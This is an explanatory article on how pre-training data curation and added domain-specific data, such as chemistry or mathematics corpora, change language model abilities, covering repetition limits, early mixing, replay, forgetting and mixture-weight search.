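# Curating pre-training data to change what a language model can do, compared with adding domain-specific data

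## How pre-training data shapes a model, and two ways to change it

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It gains most of its abilities in pre-training, the first and longest stage of its development, when it learns to predict each token in a very large body of text, called the corpus, from the tokens before it. Later stages build on these abilities, for example by fine-tuning the model on examples of a task or by using reinforcement learning to reward good answers.

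A developer can therefore change a model's abilities by changing its pre-training data. One way is curation, which means changing which parts of the existing corpus the model trains on, how often, or in what form. The other is to add domain-specific data, a separate dataset from one field such as chemistry or mathematical proofs. Either can strengthen an ability, and curation can also prevent the model from learning one. Both can unintentionally affect other abilities. Researchers measure these effects by comparing models that differ only in their training data.

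### Loss and perplexity

At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Training adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside the network) to raise p, the probability assigned to the token that actually came next. This lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p over all positions. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu et al., 2025) uses base-2 logarithms, so its losses are in bits. The loss on a token is 1 bit if the model gave it a probability of one half, 2 bits at one quarter, and 10 bits at 1 in 1,024.

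Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the loss in bits, so it is the same measurement on another scale. A loss of 3 bits is a perplexity of 8, which means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were picking among eight equally likely tokens. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, treats loss and perplexity as interchangeable and describes pre-training as training a predictor, or equivalently a compressor, on a very large corpus. (Text that a model predicts well takes few bits to store.) Loss does not depend on later reinforcement learning, and developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training, as Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

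Researchers measure a model's loss on a particular test text that they hold out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluator METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed a loss curve that OpenAI published, covering 13 models since GPT-3.5. They found that log-perplexity has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. But the test text comes from OpenAI's own codebase, so the curve tracks how well the models predict code. Their loss on other text, such as chemistry papers, may not have fallen at the same rate.

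The training loss is an average over all the tokens in the mixture, so each kind of text counts in proportion to its share. Suppose chemistry makes up 1% of the tokens. If the model improves on chemistry by one bit per token, which is a large gain, the overall loss drops by only 0.01 bits. An improvement of about 0.01 bits per token on all the other text would lower the loss just as much. A subject with a small share therefore has little influence on what the model learns.

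### Which text, and how often

This effect is clearest in factual knowledge. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the pre-training documents that mentioned the entities in each question-and-answer pair. Models answered a question better when there were more such documents. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the team estimated that the models of the day would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to become competitive on questions with little support in the pre-training data. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports the same relation across languages in successive snapshots of OLMo, an open model. The relation appeared early in training and became stronger over time.

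Whether a model learns a fact depends on how far apart the fact's appearances in training are, as well as how many there are. According to *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), a model's knowledge of a fact improves slightly each time the fact appears in training, then gradually fades as the model trains on other data. If the gap between appearances exceeds a certain threshold, the improvement is lost before the next one, and the model never becomes able to output the fact. The paper proposes this as a hypothesis about rare knowledge in general. Models tend to learn frequent facts better, but there are exceptions. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked facts over stretches of 20,000 training steps and found that models learned 8% of the facts that occurred one to ten times in a stretch and forgot 5.2% of those that occurred more than a thousand times.

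Gu and colleagues found that small models learned almost no facts from a set of biographies until its share of the training data passed a threshold. They invented hundreds of thousands of people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and mixed their biographies into educational web text. Then they pre-trained models on 32 billion tokens of the mixture and asked them to complete the facts. A model with 70 million parameters recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 10% to 25% of the tokens, and began to improve steadily only above 30%. For a model with 410 million parameters and four times as many biographies to learn, accuracy stayed near zero up to a share of 30% and reached 80% at a share of 40%.

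Longer training did not close the gap. Gu and colleagues held the share at 20% and extended the 70-million-parameter run to 512 billion tokens, so that each biography came up about 3,000 times, but accuracy stayed near zero. Their explanation, which follows from the averaging described above, is that a small model has limited capacity and lowers its total loss most by using it on web text. Biographies become worth storing only when the model or their share of the data is large enough. The shares in this experiment should not be applied to chemistry, because the biographies are random facts with no pattern to exploit, the models are tiny by current standards, and the threshold falls as models grow. The finding that a small share of specialised text can sometimes have no effect does carry over.

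### Two routes to better chemistry

Take a developer who holds a general web corpus, about 1% of it chemistry, and wants a model that is better at the subject.

The developer can rework the corpus in four ways. Reweighting draws the chemistry pages more often during training. Selection chooses individual documents, for instance by scoring every page for its similarity to chemistry exam questions and keeping those that score highest. Rewriting uses a language model to restate existing pages in another form, such as turning a rambling forum thread about titration into a clear question and answer. Filtering removes pages that a classifier marks as poor, so each remaining page makes up a larger share of the corpus. Filtering can also remove chemistry pages if the developer wants a model that lacks some chemistry knowledge.

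The developer can instead add a chemistry dataset, either by mixing it into pre-training or by training on it afterwards, which is called continued pre-training. Continued pre-training often repeats some general text to limit forgetting. Mirza, Alampara and colleagues (2025) assembled one such chemistry dataset, *ChemPile*, which contains 76.7 billion tokens. Scientific papers supply 14.1 billion tokens and chemistry-related code 18.0 billion. More than half of the total, 44.4 billion, consists of tables of molecular and material properties that the team turned into sentences with templates. Textbooks, lectures and worked problems, the material closest to what a student would read, supply only 130 million.

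In practice the two methods overlap, because curating general data can produce a domain-specific dataset. Much of ChemPile was made this way. Mirza and colleagues used a classifier to extract 3.3 billion tokens of chemistry from a large archive of biomedical literature, and they filtered general datasets to get its code. In *Essential-Web v1.0*, Hojel, Pust and colleagues (2025) applied the same approach to 23.6 billion web documents, labelling them by subject, type and quality in about 90,000 GPU-hours. With those labels, a researcher can write a query in under 15 minutes that extracts a chemistry dataset made up entirely of pages already in the crawl.

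Rewriting also blurs the line between curating data and adding it. A model that restates a page on reaction rates can correct an error or supply a missing step, which adds chemistry from the model's own training. Part of ChemPile's small collection of reasoning examples goes further, since the team distilled it from language models. The survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (Wu, 2026) counts synthetic text as data optimisation when it builds on documents already held, and excludes text that a model produces from scratch.

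A more useful way to compare the two routes is to ask whether the model trains on text it would otherwise have missed. Reweighting a corpus cannot add a fact that none of its pages contain. An extracted chemistry corpus can add new facts if an earlier quality filter had removed its pages, but if the developer was already training on all of them, it only makes chemistry a larger share of the training data.

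The stage of training at which a model sees text also matters, because later training does not always erase the effects of pre-training. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) pre-trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters, including four whose web text had different cut-off years (2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022). They fine-tuned each of the four on news, Twitter and science tasks from particular years and tested it on every year. Even when the fine-tuning data came from the right period, scores fell by about 0.4 points for each year between the pre-training text and the test data. A year's mismatch in the fine-tuning data lowered scores by more, 2.8 points, and these results concern the age of text, not its subject. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), by a team at the data company DatologyAI, cites evidence that reasoning data helps more in pre-training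 than when developers introduce it only in fine-tuning, and that unsafe behaviours from pre-training are harder to remove afterwards.

### The fixed token budget

Each training token costs money, so developers usually decide in advance how many tokens to train on. Using more of one kind of text then means using less of another.

Suppose the chemistry developer has enough compute to train on 1 trillion tokens. At a share of 1%, chemistry gets 10 billion of them. Raising the share to 5% gives it 50 billion, and the extra 40 billion must come out of the 990 billion tokens of other data. If every other subject shrinks by the same proportion, each loses about 4%, which may do little harm. The cut could be severe if it all came from a single source. For example, if the original plan included 50 billion tokens of computer code, only 10 billion would remain.

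The other limit is the supply of domain data. If only 10 billion tokens of chemistry exist, the model trains on each of them five times instead of once. One full pass over a dataset is an epoch, and the number of epochs is the length of the run multiplied by the dataset's share, divided by the dataset's size, which here is 1 trillion × 0.05 ÷ 10 billion = 5. How much chemistry is available depends on which text the developer will accept. Fifty billion tokens is about two-thirds of an epoch of the whole of ChemPile, three and a half epochs of its scientific papers alone, or about 385 epochs of its educational material alone.

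A single run can thus train for many more epochs on one part of a corpus than on another. When biographies made up a tenth of the mixture, Gu and colleagues' models went through them about 100 times in 32 billion tokens of training, but completed less than one epoch of the web text. Some repetition helps, because models have difficulty acquiring knowledge from a single pass. Too much leads to overfitting, in which loss keeps falling on the training text but rises on held-out text of the same kind.

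That point depends on what other text the model is trained on alongside the repeated text. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, the DatologyAI team used specialised datasets of about 300 million tokens each, one of them from ChemPile. When one of these datasets made up 5% of a 200-billion-token run, the model trained on it for roughly 33 epochs, and the general text in the rest of the run kept the model from memorising it. When the team fine-tuned on a specialised dataset alone, held-out loss began to rise after about five epochs.

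### Corpora and benchmarks

Most web-scale corpora descend from Common Crawl, a public archive that has collected more than 250 billion web pages over 18 years. FineWeb-Edu is a 1.3-trillion-token subset of Common Crawl, made up of pages that a classifier rated highly for educational value. DCLM-Baseline has about 3.6 trillion tokens. It contains the 10% of documents that, after duplicates and obvious junk were removed, most resembled written instructions and posts from a forum where people explain things simply. Neither dataset was selected for a technical field, and technical text is scarce in Common Crawl. Hojel and colleagues put mathematics at less than 0.5% of it.

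Experiments on data usually report results on a handful of standard tests.

| Benchmark | What it asks | What it mostly tests |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from school level to professional exams | School and university knowledge |
| ARC | Multiple-choice science questions from school exams | School knowledge |
| HellaSwag | Which of four endings sensibly continues a description of an everyday scene | Everyday common sense |
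| PIQA | Which of two methods would achieve a practical goal, often a household one | Everyday common sense about physical things |
| GSM8K | Word problems in school arithmetic that take several steps | Step-by-step arithmetic |
| MATH | Problems from secondary-school mathematics competitions | Harder mathematical problem-solving |

The difference between school knowledge and common sense matters when interpreting benchmark results. Hugging Face's *FineWeb* report says that FineWeb-Edu beats other open web datasets on "educational benchmarks" such as MMLU and ARC, roughly as one would hope, since its pages were chosen for their educational value. That result is not evidence of a gain on HellaSwag or PIQA, which test common sense.

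An experiment by Hojel and colleagues shows how far changing only the training text can move a model's scores. They pre-trained a model of 2.3 billion parameters on 320 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline, then trained copies of it on 80 billion more tokens from different sources. The copy that continued with DCLM-Baseline scored 4.8% on GSM8K and 4.4% on MATH. Another copy, which went through the 32 billion tokens of the mathematics dataset FineMath 3+ two and a half times, scored 26.4% and 11.7%. The difference was smaller on the mathematics subjects of MMLU, where the FineMath copy scored 32.3%, the DCLM-Baseline copy scored 27.0%, and guessing gives 25%. Using FineMath also combines curation with adding domain-specific data, because its makers extracted it from Common Crawl. When Hojel and colleagues labelled its documents by subject, only 61.9% counted as mathematics, and much of the rest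 was physics and economics. The comparison used only mathematics tests, so it doesn't show how the additional 80 billion tokens affected the model's other abilities.

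## Adding domain-specific data during or after pre-training

A developer can use a dataset from one field in three ways. Most commonly, they fine-tune a finished model on the dataset alone, usually for several epochs, until held-out loss starts to rise. Many developers fine-tune on questions and answers, but most of the experiments below used ordinary domain text and the same next-token objective as pre-training. Continued pre-training also trains a finished model on domain text, but with a larger corpus and usually with some general text mixed in, which is called replay. Developers can also mix the dataset into pre-training from the start, as a few per cent of the training data, and repeat it throughout the run.

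These choices require very different amounts of training. Five epochs of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens is 1.5 billion tokens of training, which anyone with an open model can do. Mixing in the data from the start requires a whole pre-training run, so it makes sense only if it produces a better model, or a smaller one that does the same job.

### Mixing the data in from the start

*The Finetuner's Fallacy*, which the DatologyAI team published in March 2026, directly compares early mixing with fine-tuning. DatologyAI sells data curation to companies that train models, so it has a commercial interest in showing that decisions about pre-training data matter.

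The team pre-trained 1-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens. A fixed share of the tokens, δ, came from one specialised dataset and the rest from Dolma, a general corpus. The team tried shares of 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 2% and 5% with three datasets of about 300 million tokens each. MusicPile is largely tunes in text notation, ProofPile contains formal mathematical proofs, and the chemistry set came from the educational, reasoning and instruction parts of ChemPile. The team then fine-tuned every model on the same specialised dataset until held-out loss stopped falling, and kept the best result from a search over learning rates. The experiment therefore compares models that trained on the domain data only during fine-tuning with models that also trained on it during pre-training.

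The number of passes over the dataset is E = T·δ/|D|, where T is the number of pre-training tokens, δ is the share of those tokens that come from the dataset, and |D| is the size of the dataset in tokens. With 200 billion pre-training tokens and a dataset of 300 million, a share of 5% gives about 33 passes, 2% gives about 13, and 1% gives about 7. A share of 0.1% covers only two-thirds of the dataset.

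Early mixing gave a lower domain loss after fine-tuning on all three datasets.

| Dataset | Reduction in domain loss | Saving in pre-training tokens | Share of the gap between 1B and 3B models closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MusicPile | 2.0% | 1.75 times | 81% |
| ProofPile | 1.5% | 1.56 times | 133% |
| ChemPile | 0.8% | 1.40 times | 23% |

A saving of 1.75 times means that a model with early exposure needed about 114 billion tokens of pre-training to perform as well after fine-tuning as the ordinary model did with 200 billion. For the last column, the team pre-trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Dolma alone, then fine-tuned it. On proofs, the small model with early exposure ended up with a lower loss than the large model without it.

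The small model overtook the large one on proofs partly because the large one was barely better there. Tripling the model's size reduced the loss by roughly 3.5% on chemistry, 2.5% on music and only 1.1% on proofs, estimated by dividing the first column by the last. On chemistry, which is closer to ordinary web text, using the larger model reduced the loss about four times as much as early mixing did.

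The reductions in loss look small, but at 200 billion tokens early mixing raised accuracy by up to 6 percentage points on a multiple-choice version of MATH and by up to 4 points on a test of music theory.

After pre-training, the models had about the same loss on general text whether or not they had trained on domain data. During fine-tuning, the models with early exposure forgot less. The team explains that these models started fine-tuning with a lower domain loss and so needed less adjustment. They also overfitted less, with a lower loss on held-out text at the same training loss, even when they had already made 33 passes over the dataset.

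The team also argues that pre-training a specialised 1B model can be cheaper overall than fine-tuning an existing 3B one. Pre-training costs more upfront, but the smaller model is cheaper to run, and the team estimates that the savings cover the extra cost after about 1 trillion tokens of use. However, the 3B model in this comparison was pre-trained on only 200 billion tokens. A company can usually fine-tune an off-the-shelf model pre-trained on far more, so the real alternative is probably stronger than the one in the experiment.

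### When early mixing fails

Early mixing helps less when the general corpus already covers the domain. The DatologyAI team tested this on English-to-Japanese translation with 160-million-parameter models, varying the amount of ordinary Japanese text in the pre-training corpus. Adding translated sentence pairs early reduced the final loss by about 2% when Japanese made up 10% of the corpus, and by about 5% when it made up 0.1%.

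Early mixing can also do harm when the dataset is very small. The team cut MusicPile down to subsets of 30 million and 3 million tokens. Mixing in either subset early still helped in runs of 40 billion tokens, but from 120 billion tokens on, the gains shrank and sometimes turned negative. Repetition may be the reason. By the repetition formula, a 200-billion-token run makes 67 passes over the 3-million-token subset even when its share of the training data is only 0.1%.

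Adding the 30-million-token music subset late in training worked better than mixing it in from the start. The team took a model trained on 180 billion tokens of general text and trained it on 20 billion more, with a 1% share of music. The model went through the subset about 7 times, the same number as with a 0.1% share over the whole run, so less repetition alone cannot explain the advantage. With the 3-million-token subset, the model still made 67 passes and overfitted. A developer with so little text might do better using it to select similar pages from the general corpus.

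The best share also falls as the run gets longer. With the full 300 million tokens of music, a 10% share was best for runs under 30 billion tokens, but runs with that share began to overfit somewhere between 50 and 70 billion, after roughly 17 to 23 passes over the music. At 200 billion tokens, the best shares were between 2% and 5%. At about 280 billion, 2% overtook 5%, after 19 passes over the music in the 2% run and 47 in the 5% run.

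To choose a share without running every combination, the team fitted a formula for the domain loss on held-out text:

L(T) = A·T^b + C + G·T^g

The first two terms describe the loss on the training text, which falls as T grows because b is negative. The last term is the gap between training loss and held-out loss, which widens because g is positive. All the coefficients except A depend on the share δ. After fitting the formula to runs with shares up to 5%, the team correctly predicted that the 10% run would start to overfit at around 70 billion tokens.

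### How many passes scarce data can support

Anyone with a small dataset needs to know how many times a model can usefully train on the same text. An older rule of thumb is about four times, but it comes from experiments that repeated the entire corpus. The limit is higher when the repeated text is mixed with fresh general text. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 models at Apple, with 101 million to 805 million parameters, on mixtures of scarce and plentiful text. The scarce text was in a language such as German or Swahili, or from a domain such as mathematics. The best number of passes over the scarce text rose with the length of the training run and reached 15 to 20.

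Their model of the process explains the difference. Suppose the scarce dataset has D tokens and the run makes r passes over it. Sedova and colleagues treat those passes as equivalent to this many tokens of fresh domain text:

D·(1 + k·(1 − e^(−(r−1)/k)))

The constant k describes how quickly repeated text loses its value. The first pass counts in full and each later one counts for less. If k were 10, for example, 11 passes over a dataset would be worth about 7.3 datasets of fresh text, 31 passes would be worth about 10.5, and no number of passes would be worth more than 11. The run never repeats its general tokens, so they keep their full value. A run on one repeated corpus has no fresh text to add, so it stops improving much sooner.

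The number of passes over the domain data is a better guide than its share of the training mixture. For a German dataset of 50 million tokens, the best share was 9.5% for the smallest model and 1.9% for one with 539 million parameters. Both models trained on roughly 100 tokens per parameter, so the larger one trained on about five times as many tokens, and both shares amount to about 20 passes over the German data. The number of passes does not have to be exact, since a wide range gave nearly the same loss. Where a developer can decide how strictly to define the domain, including slightly less relevant text can be better than repeating the most relevant text again.

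Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), at Tsinghua University and ByteDance, found much lower numbers in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*. They tested one to seven passes, and the best count was about five for mathematics and lower for code, Wikipedia and medical text. One possible reason is that their datasets were much larger relative to the run. Each held between 2.5% and 10% as many tokens as the whole run, so five passes over the largest filled half of training and left far less general text to prevent overfitting. The best count also fell with dataset size in an Apple experiment with two scarce domains, from around 30 when the datasets were small to below 7 when they were 25 times larger. But dataset size may not be the full explanation, because Li and colleagues found that it had almost no effect within their own fourfold range.

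The domain mattered most in their experiments. Models could use more passes over predictable text, meaning text on which they could reach a lower loss. The correlation between that loss and the number of useful passes was −0.94, but it comes from only four domains.

The effect of model size on the best repetition count depends on whether the number of training tokens also changes. If the number of tokens stays fixed, a larger model memorises the repeated text sooner and the best count falls. If it grows in proportion to the model, as Li and colleagues argue it does in practice, the best count rises slightly.

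Choosing the wrong number of passes can waste training and produce a much worse model. Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, drew 80% of the training tokens from a pool of only 100 million. With a mathematical dataset called Proof-Pile-2, a model of 50 million parameters did better with 16 passes than with 8. At 520 million parameters, 8 passes did better by about 0.75 bits per token, a very large margin, with half as much training. Both models had the same number of training tokens at each count, so the larger one had far fewer per parameter. A pilot experiment should therefore keep the ratio of tokens to parameters that the final run will have. Li and colleagues expect such a pilot, if it errs, to favor too little repetition. As another safeguard, Wang and Kanamori suggest fitting loss curves from several small models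 and trying three candidate counts on the large one. On medical and legal text, the three candidates included the best of the seven counts they had first set out to test, at both 200 million and 520 million parameters.

### Replay when pre-training is already finished

Most developers start from a model someone else pre-trained, so they cannot mix in domain-specific data early. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, measured how much these developers can recover by changing only the later stages of training. They trained 150-million-parameter models on 4 billion tokens, of which only 4 million were distinct target data. The targets were mathematics, code, and instruction following.

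Kotha and Liang measure data efficiency, where a value of 2 means that the baseline method would have needed twice as much target data to reach the same loss. Mixing general text into fine-tuning, known as replay, raised efficiency by a factor of up to 1.87. This is surprising at first, because developers normally use replay to protect general abilities, and here it improved performance in the target domain. Kotha and Liang offer two possible reasons. Fine-tuning starts with a brief period of instability, which replay reduces slightly, and a model trained only on a small, noisy sample easily overfits to it.

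Changing the schedule for the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, made a bigger difference than replay. In ordinary fine-tuning, the learning rate falls to near zero by the end of pre-training and is raised again for the new data. Kotha and Liang instead used one continuous schedule and placed the target data at the end, while the learning rate was falling, which developers call mid-training. This improved data efficiency over ordinary fine-tuning by 9.9 times for code, 6.4 times for mathematics and 2.8 times for instructions. Adding replay improved it by up to another 2.06 times.

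They then allowed some of the target data into the earlier stage as well. This brought further improvement for mathematics and instructions, but not for code. Changing the last stage alone achieved 67% of the possible gain for mathematics and 46% for instructions, measured on a logarithmic scale. Replay stopped helping once three-quarters of the target data was in the early stage.

The result for code conflicts with the DatologyAI team's conclusion that early mixing helps most when a domain is far from web text. Code was the furthest of the three targets from the general corpus, whose makers had filtered code out, but it alone gained nothing from early mixing. The code dataset was tiny, and the DatologyAI team also found that tiny datasets do better when added late, but the instruction dataset was equally tiny and gained the most from early mixing. Distance from web text therefore doesn't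 reliably predict, on its own, whether early mixing will help.

The two studies also differ on how far replay can replace early exposure. When the DatologyAI team fine-tuned on music with 10% or 20% general text, the ordinary model improved but remained well behind the one that had trained on music from the start. The replay results hold for larger models in at least two practical cases. Kotha and Liang fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and found that replay raised its accuracy at navigating websites by up to 4.5% and at answering questions in Basque by up to 2%. They did not have Llama's training data, so they used public datasets instead. Replay also lengthens training, and a run takes twice as long if half the steps are general text.

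In continued pre-training, developers must decide how much of each kind of general text to replay, and they have mostly done this by hand. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Data Mixing Agent*, trained a model to do it. They collected many sequences of mixtures and the benchmark results that followed, then used reinforcement learning on this data to teach the model to choose the next mixture. In continued pre-training on mathematics, the agent balanced mathematical and general scores better than strong baselines did, and it used less general text. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Data Mixing Agent* (2025), the agent learned to set 52 proportions and then worked on four different models and two ways of dividing up the data without further training. Reusing the agent avoids collecting new training sequences, which takes a lot of computing. Because the agent chooses among texts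 the developer already has, it is a method of curation applied to the later stage of training.

### Whether the new ability survives further training

A specialised model often goes through another round of training, for instance when a customer adapts it to a new task. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) studied whether including specialist data in pre-training makes the first specialisation last longer. They pre-trained models of 135 million parameters on about 10 billion tokens of web text, trained them on music until held-out loss stopped improving, and then fine-tuned them on chemistry. The models differed only in how much of the music dataset the pre-training mixture also included, from none to one full pass.

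Immediately after the music stage, the models were almost equally good at music, so a developer who tested them then, before release, would have seen no reason to prefer one over another. But the more music a model had trained on during pre-training, the less of it the model forgot during the chemistry stage.

Some of this benefit might come from training on more music, so Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment with every model making exactly one pass over the music data, split in different proportions between the two stages. Keeping all of it for the later stage gave the best result before the chemistry stage, but moving some of it into pre-training gave a better result afterward. The best split therefore depends on whether anyone will train the model again.

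They explain the effect with a simplified network of two linear layers. Pre-training this network on general text alone never develops the features that only the specialised task uses, and later training cannot create them from nothing. Later training has to adjust features shared with other tasks instead, and the next round of fine-tuning overwrites those adjustments. A little early exposure to the specialised task develops separate features, which training on later tasks does not change. They proved this only for the toy model and did not look for such features in the language models.

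The benefit also appeared with instruction data instead of music or chemistry data, and in models with 1 billion parameters. Adding 1% replay to the specialisation stage helped further, as did dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. At 1 billion parameters, replay improved the specialised ability less but still helped preserve general performance. The study covers only supervised fine-tuning, so it is not known whether the effect persists after reinforcement learning.

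Early exposure barely changed the immediate result in this study, whereas the DatologyAI team saw a clear improvement. The likely reason is that training made at most one pass over the domain data in this study and up to 33 in DatologyAI's. The two studies are not fully independent, since Aditi Raghunathan of Carnegie Mellon University contributed to both. A conference paper, *Mix Early, Forget Less*, reports that putting a few per cent of relevant data into pre-training reduces later forgetting, and that replay and dropout add to the effect. Its claims match those of Feng and colleagues so closely that it should not count as separate confirmation.

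### What specialisation costs

Most of the studies so far measured forgetting as a rise in average loss, which gives little idea of what a model can no longer do. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) instead gave models multiple-choice tests before and after further training. They counted how many individual answers went from right to wrong (forgetting) and how many went from wrong to right (which they call backward transfer).

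An average score can hide most of this movement. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly before specialisation and 58 afterwards. It may have lost 12 correct answers and gained 10 others. Some of those changes are luck, because a model guessing among four options will sometimes be right the first time and wrong the second. Harmon and colleagues estimate the effect of luck from the scores. With 40 wrong answers and three wrong options per question, about 40/3 ≈ 13.3 of the right answers were probably lucky guesses. The model got 42% of the questions wrong the second time, so about 13.3 × 0.42 ≈ 5.6 lucky answers would turn wrong by chance. That leaves about 6 of the 12 lost answers as real forgetting.

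They applied this method to Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen2.5-Math, two sets of models that Alibaba made by continuing to pre-train its general Qwen2.5 models to specialise in programming and mathematics. The tests covered subjects from common sense and logic to law and medicine. All figures below are corrected for guessing.

| Model | Questions it knew before | Forgotten | Forgotten, as a share of what it knew | Newly correct |
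|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder, 3B | 50.9% | 6.8% | 13% | 5.1% |
| Coder, 7B | 60.4% | 7.6% | 13% | 6.2% |
| Coder, 14B | 71.8% | 8.0% | 11% | 4.2% |
| Coder, 32B | 74.6% | 6.4% | 9% | 5.1% |
| Math, 7B | 60.4% | 12.9% | 21% | 6.3% |

The absolute amount of forgetting in the coding models rose slightly with model size and then fell. Larger models started with more knowledge, however, and the share they lost fell from 13% to 9% as size increased. Forgetting was much greater in the mathematics model than in the coding model of the same size.

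The specialised training helped little with other subjects. The 7B coding model gained 13.8% of the common-sense questions and lost 9.0%, but in science and technology it gained 2.8% and lost 5.9%. The mathematics model lost 20.0% of the questions in law, history and similar subjects and gained 1.6%. Even on the mathematics questions, it lost 7.5% and gained 4.3%. These were multiple-choice questions that included formal logic and econometrics, so the result does not mean the model had become worse at mathematics in general. It does suggest that skill at the kind of problem a model specialises in may not carry over to related kinds.

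Some of the apparent forgetting is a change in how the models respond. A coding model might answer a question about a US president and then continue with a block of program code, which kept the scoring software from finding the answer. Harmon and colleagues reduced this problem by showing the models worked examples first. Without the examples, forgetting looked much worse. A wrong answer on these tests can mean that the knowledge is harder to draw out rather than lost.

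The comparison also uses finished commercial models, so we cannot separate the effect of the domain data from the effects of Alibaba's other choices. None of the early-mixing studies counted lost answers this way. Their models kept a lower loss on general text, but that does not show which facts they retained.

Repairing the damage afterwards is difficult. One method that takes little compute is merging, which averages the parameters of the general and specialised models to try to keep the strengths of both. When Harmon and colleagues tried this with the 7B coding model, even a small contribution from the general model made the results worse.

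## Changing the proportions of an existing corpus

To reweight a corpus, the developer first divides it into parts. Researchers call these parts domains, but a domain in this sense can be any group of documents, such as all the pages from one website, all the pages about health, or all the tutorials.

A mixture is a list of weights, one for each of the m domains:

p = (p₁, p₂, …, pₘ), where every pᵢ ≥ 0 and p₁ + p₂ + … + pₘ = 1

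In a run of R tokens, the model trains on pᵢ·R tokens from domain i. The natural mixture gives each domain a weight equal to its share of the available text, so chemistry in the earlier example has a weight of 0.01.

Good proportions are hard to find because there are so many options. With 17 domains and weights in steps of 1%, there are more than 10 billion billion possible mixtures, and the only sure way to evaluate one is to train a full-sized model on it.

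### Learning the weights from small models

Developers at first chose weights by judgement. For the Pile, a collection of 22 text sources that researchers often use in experiments, they used rules of thumb. In *DoReMi*, Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) calculated the weights instead. They trained a reference model of 280 million parameters on the Pile's usual mixture, then a second model of the same size. During the second run, an algorithm repeatedly raised the weights of the sources on which the second model's loss exceeded the reference model's by the most. They then used the average weights over that run to train a model with 8 billion parameters.

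The large model scored 6.5 percentage points higher on average over five tasks than one trained on the usual mixture, and it reached that model's accuracy in 2.6 times fewer steps. The method had raised the weight of Pile-CC, the Pile's sample of general web pages, from 11% to 61% and cut that of scientific preprints from 10.5% to 0.4%. But when Xie and colleagues repeated the calculation with 1-billion-parameter models, a different web collection gained the most weight, so the method does not produce a single best mixture.

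Most later methods use many small training runs, each with a fixed mixture. In *RegMix*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) used the 17 sources of the Pile that were free of copyright problems. They drew 512 random mixtures, some with extreme weights, and trained a proxy model with about 1 million parameters on 1 billion tokens of each. Each run produced one data point, which paired the mixture with the model's loss on held-out web pages from Pile-CC.

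The next step is to fit a function that predicts the score of a mixture nobody has tried. The simplest version is a linear regression:

y = ω₀ + ω₁x₁ + ω₂x₂ + … + ωₙxₙ + ε

Here xᵢ is the weight of domain i, y is the score, and ε is the error. The coefficient ωᵢ describes how the score changes as domain i gets more weight. Suppose the score is a loss, ω₀ is 3, and the coefficients are 0.2 for web pages and 0.4 for forums. An even split gives a predicted loss of 3.3, and web pages alone give 3.2.

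A linear formula always predicts the lowest loss for training on a single domain, the one with the lowest coefficient, because every token moved there lowers the predicted loss by the same amount. In practice, the first few per cent of a source usually help more than the next few, and some sources help only in combination. Liu and colleagues therefore also used LightGBM, which adds up many small decision trees and can represent such effects. They tested both methods on 64 new mixtures, using models with 1 billion parameters and 25 times as many training tokens. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual order of the mixtures (1 is a perfect match, 0 is no relation) was 0.97 for LightGBM and 0.88 for the linear formula.

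Once the function is fitted, predicting the scores of a million mixtures takes less than 10 seconds of processor time. Liu and colleagues averaged the 100 mixtures with the best predicted scores and trained the large model on the result. The procedure depends on small and large models ranking mixtures in the same order.

On 14 tasks, most of them about common sense and reading, a 1-billion-parameter model averaged 45.1% with the Pile's hand-set weights, 46.8% with DoReMi's and 47.3% with RegMix's. RegMix used about a tenth as much compute as DoReMi to find its mixture. However, a model trained on Pile-CC alone also averaged 46.8%, without any search for a mixture. Training only on web pages therefore achieved about three-quarters of RegMix's gain over the hand-set weights.

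That result depends on the target. Liu and colleagues searched for the mixture with the lowest loss on web pages because that loss tracked the scores on their 14 tasks better than the loss on Wikipedia or any other source did. None of those tasks tested programming or advanced mathematics. A developer who wants a model that is better at chemistry would have to replace y with another measure, such as the loss on correct answers to chemistry questions, and would probably get a very different mixture.

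### Making the search cheaper

Choosing proxy runs at random wastes compute on mixtures that earlier results already suggest are poor. *ADMIRE-BayesOpt* (Chen, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the results so far to choose each new run, looking for mixtures whose predicted score is good or uncertain. The method also chooses the size of the next proxy model, so it can run many experiments on small models first and a few on larger ones later. It found the best mixture for a 7-billion-parameter model over 500% faster than RegMix, though that mixture was for instruction fine-tuning, not pre-training.

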